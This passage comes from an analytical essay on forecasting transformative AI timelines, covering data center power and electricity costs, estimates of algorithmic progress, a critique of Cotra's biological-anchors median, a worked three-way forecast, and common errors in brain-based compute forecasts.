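The sites are growing faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Dividing the annual growth factor for capacity by the one for power gives a 43% annual gain in capacity per watt, close to the 40% that Rahman measured for chips. Growth in power may soon slow. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the spring of 2028, so the record would take 19 months to slightly more than double, though companies could still start building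 something larger.

All the world's AI data centers could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That year, Anthropic expected the American AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centers could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, close to the average of 120 gigawatts that all American industry used in 2025.

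It is less clear whether power companies can keep up. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. The main shortage is in equipment. Buyers of large transformers used to wait two to two and a half years and now wait four or five. One Ohio utility has stopped connecting new data centers.

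Developers have ways to get power without waiting for the grid to expand, though. Ostrovsky describes how xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Data centers could also agree to use less power when demand peaks. If this reduced their annual consumption by 0.25%, the existing grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts.

These shortages will constrain the total amount of AI the world can run sooner than they constrain a single training run. A 100-megawatt run uses about 1/300 of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025, so a developer could supply a much larger run by moving power from other work.

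### What the electricity costs

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year to own and operate. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, that the hardware draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overhead add 14% to that draw. Electricity then costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual total would rise to about $13 billion and electricity's share would fall below 5%.

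On these figures, the run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $2.3 billion, including about $160 million for electricity. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of the run by only 7%.

### Turning orders of magnitude into years

A forecaster can convert an error in the compute requirement into an error in the date by dividing logarithms:

years = log₁₀(error factor) ÷ log₁₀(annual growth in effective compute)

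Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's figures, puts this growth at 10.7-fold a year, compared with Cotra's forecast of 3.6-fold. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by about 1.0 year at the measured rate and 1.8 years at the forecast rate. A tenfold error in brain FLOP/s changes Cotra's training requirement about 63-fold, which moves the date by about 1.7 and 3.2 years, respectively.

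The old forecast expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI also measured growth of 3.6 times a year, but in physical compute alone. Multiplying that by a threefold annual gain from algorithms gives growth in effective compute of roughly 10.7 times a year.

The same formula converts the efficiency gap into time. Suppose developers could buy chips that matched the brain's 5×10¹³ FLOP per joule at the same price and speed as today's. If money limits them, they save almost all of the 7% they spend on electricity and buy more chips with it. At 10.7-fold annual growth, that brings the date forward by 11 days. If power limits them instead, and they can afford as many chips as they can plug in, they get 50 times as much compute, which brings the date forward by 1.7 years.

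### Why the 2050s median failed

Alexander blames the failed median forecast mainly on Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She came close on how many FLOP a dollar would buy. She also didn't account for training runs getting longer, but that was a smaller mistake.

Cotra based her estimate of 30% a year mostly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown, which compared six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. By 2019, matching the 2012 system AlexNet took 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a task that no system can yet do. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, and later research found much faster gains on hard tasks. Cotra had written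 that she spent less time on this input than on any other main component of the model.

A rough calculation supports him, with a qualification. Alexander estimates that AGI requires about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the AI of 2020. The table shows when effective compute would reach that level at different growth rates. Cotra's trends after 2025 combine to give growth of about 2.4-fold a year, because she expected spending to grow more slowly from then on.

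| Growth in effective compute from 2020 | Date reached |
| --- | --- |
| 3.6-fold a year to 2025, then Cotra's slower trends | 2049 |
| The same, but with algorithms improving threefold a year | 2035 |
| Physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year throughout, with algorithms improving 30% a year | 2038 |
| Both corrections, or 10.7-fold a year | 2032 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithmic progress removes 14 of the 17 years. Correcting only the assumption about physical compute removes 11, provided compute keeps growing at its recent pace well into the 2030s. So Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress, but the slowdown in spending she expected mattered almost as much.

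Faster growth may not fully explain Crox's date of 2030 either. He updated Tom Davidson's model, which adds AI that speeds up AI research. In a 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model that changed the inputs one at a time, faster growth moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Also cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2×10³² effective FLOP moved it to late 2028. That cut was based on a judgment about how much AI research 2024 systems could automate, not on any measurement of the brain.

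Critics of the retrospective give more credit to reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. They point out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times its predecessor's. Cotra's model had no term for the extra computation used in answering. Alexander acknowledges a change of pace around 2024 but considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. He and the critics could both be right, since this extra computation can bring a capability forward by a year or two without changing the longer trend.

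### How fast algorithms really improve

Researchers also disagree about the threefold rate itself. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports it with separate evidence, deriving a rate of about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models after dividing out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate alongside two others, a halving of the compute needed every eight months and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

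Estimates based on benchmark scores are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of four- to eightfold a year, depending on the method and the family of models, with some intervals running from no gain to tenfold. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The developer of the first transformative model can't benefit from that kind of catching up, because there is no earlier model to match.

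*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a lower estimate, 2.1-fold a year, and raises a more basic objection. It attributes 88% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. These changes help large models a great deal but small models only a little, so part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from developers building larger models.

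| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Years that a tenfold error in the requirement is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3-fold | 1.5 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 1.1 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 8-fold | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| MIRI, for catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The last column assumes that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Although the estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by no more than about a year and a half under any of them.

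The objection about scale matters more if power runs short. If the power for the largest training run stopped growing, better chips would still increase physical compute by 40% a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year and take 1.6 years to rise tenfold. That is faster than Cotra forecast even with growing budgets. But if 88% of the gain from algorithms depends on scale, slower growth in physical compute would slow that part of the gain too. If each tenfold increase in physical compute multiplies that part by the same factor, effective compute would grow only about 2.1-fold a year and take a little over three years to rise tenfold.

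### One forecast, run three ways

The effect of brain energy data on a forecast date is easiest to see when everything else in the forecast is held fixed. The forecast here starts at the end of 2026 with a training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days at 10¹² FLOP per joule, for a total of 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, or 729-fold, so matching this run with 2020 algorithms would take 6.3×10²⁹ FLOP.

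The compute requirement comes from Cotra's medium-horizon neural network anchor, which has a median of 3×10³⁴ FLOP. Her tenfold engineering adjustment raises this by a factor of about 63; without it, the median is 5×10³² FLOP. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

The first version makes no energy adjustment. Effective compute has to rise about 800-fold, which takes 2.8 years.

In the second, the forecaster multiplies the compute requirement by 100, the typical gap between artifacts and organs. This raises the requirement to 5×10³⁴ FLOP, a little above Cotra's original median, and adds 1.9 years to the forecast.

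The third version applies the efficiency gap only to available compute. At the brain's efficiency, the starting run would perform 4.3×10²⁸ FLOP. Today's hardware is 50 times less efficient, so the forecaster divides by 50 and gets 8.6×10²⁶. This matches the first version's starting point because the chips' measured efficiency already included the gap. Only the growth rate changes, because the forecaster now calculates it from energy. Power doubles every ten months, and each year chips become 40% more efficient and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows about 9.6-fold a year.

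| Version | Compute required, 2020 algorithms | Annual growth in effective compute | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No energy adjustment | 5×10³² FLOP | 10.7-fold | Late 2029 |
| Hundredfold penalty on compute required | 5×10³⁴ FLOP | 10.7-fold | Late 2031 |
| Gap applied only to affordable compute | 5×10³² FLOP | 9.6-fold | End of 2029 |

The dates are no more reliable than the anchor and trends behind them. They mark when a developer could complete the run, which may be well before the world economy changes. The differences between the dates are more reliable. Putting the gap on the supply side moves the date by less than two months, while the penalty on the requirement moves it by almost two years. Using the old growth rates, with algorithms improving only 30% a year, moves the first date to 2036 and the second to 2039, so the assumption about algorithms has a larger effect than the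 penalty.

In the third version, the run would draw about 1.2 gigawatts by the end of 2029, slightly more than New Carlisle could draw in November 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of annual costs, the run would cost about $2.7 billion. If power for the largest run grew only 65% a year, as it has since GPT-3, the date would slip to the middle of 2030. If power did not grow but algorithms still improved threefold, it would slip to the second half of 2031, about as late as with the hundredfold penalty.

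Power becomes a serious obstacle if the compute requirement is much higher. Cotra's long-horizon anchor, again without the engineering adjustment, is 1.6×10³⁶ FLOP. On the same trends, a developer would reach it in 2033 with a run that drew about 22 gigawatts. That is more than twice the 10 gigawatts that Ostrovsky thinks a frontier run could need by 2030, and about three-quarters of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025. A forecaster can therefore almost ignore the electricity supply when using shorter-horizon anchors, but has to model it in detail when using long-horizon ones.

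### Checking someone else's forecast

Some forecasts mistakenly count the efficiency gap twice, in both the compute required and the compute affordable. Better chips should not change the compute required, so a forecast in which they do contains this mistake. In Cotra's formula, multiplying the model's FLOP/s by a gap of 50 raises the training requirement about 1,100-fold, which delays the date by 3.0 years at the measured growth rate and 5.5 years at the rate projected in Cotra's model.

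Another common mistake is to use the compute needed to emulate a brain as an estimate of the compute needed for AI. The usual signs are a brain estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more and a source that describes ion channels or time steps. Replacing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 10¹⁸ in Cotra's formula adds 5.4 orders of magnitude to the training requirement, which delays the forecast by about five years at the measured rate. With the 4.4×10²³ FLOP/s implied by Stiefel and Coggan's simulation, the delay would be about 15 years.

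A forecast may also compare a chip's peak rating with the brain's average power. The rated FLOP per joule is about six times what a data center delivers, so using it in the power equation gives a date about nine months too early. Using a sparse rating makes the date another three or four months too early.

Confusing the energy or compute needed to run a model with the amount needed to train it distorts a forecast more. Running a model is measured as a rate, in watts or FLOP/s, and training as a total, in joules or FLOP, so the units often reveal the mistake. The earliest forecasts based on the brain's computation used only operations per second. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999, and that in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg settled on the late 2020s. Applied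 literally with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the method gives 2022, when a single H100 could perform that many 16-bit operations a second. Kurzweil and Legg's date may yet prove more accurate than Cotra's, but they reached it without estimating how much compute training would take.

Finally, a ratio between AI and the brain needs a date. If an AI design needs 100 times as many FLOP as a brain for the same work, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the difference disappears in about four years, or almost 18 at Cotra's 30% a year. Applying the same ratio to 2026 and 2040 assumes that algorithms stop improving. The opposite error is to lower the ratio each year and also multiply affordable compute by the gain from algorithms, which counts the same progress twice. Over ten years at threefold a year, that would make the compute requirement look almost 60,000 times easier to meet than it is.
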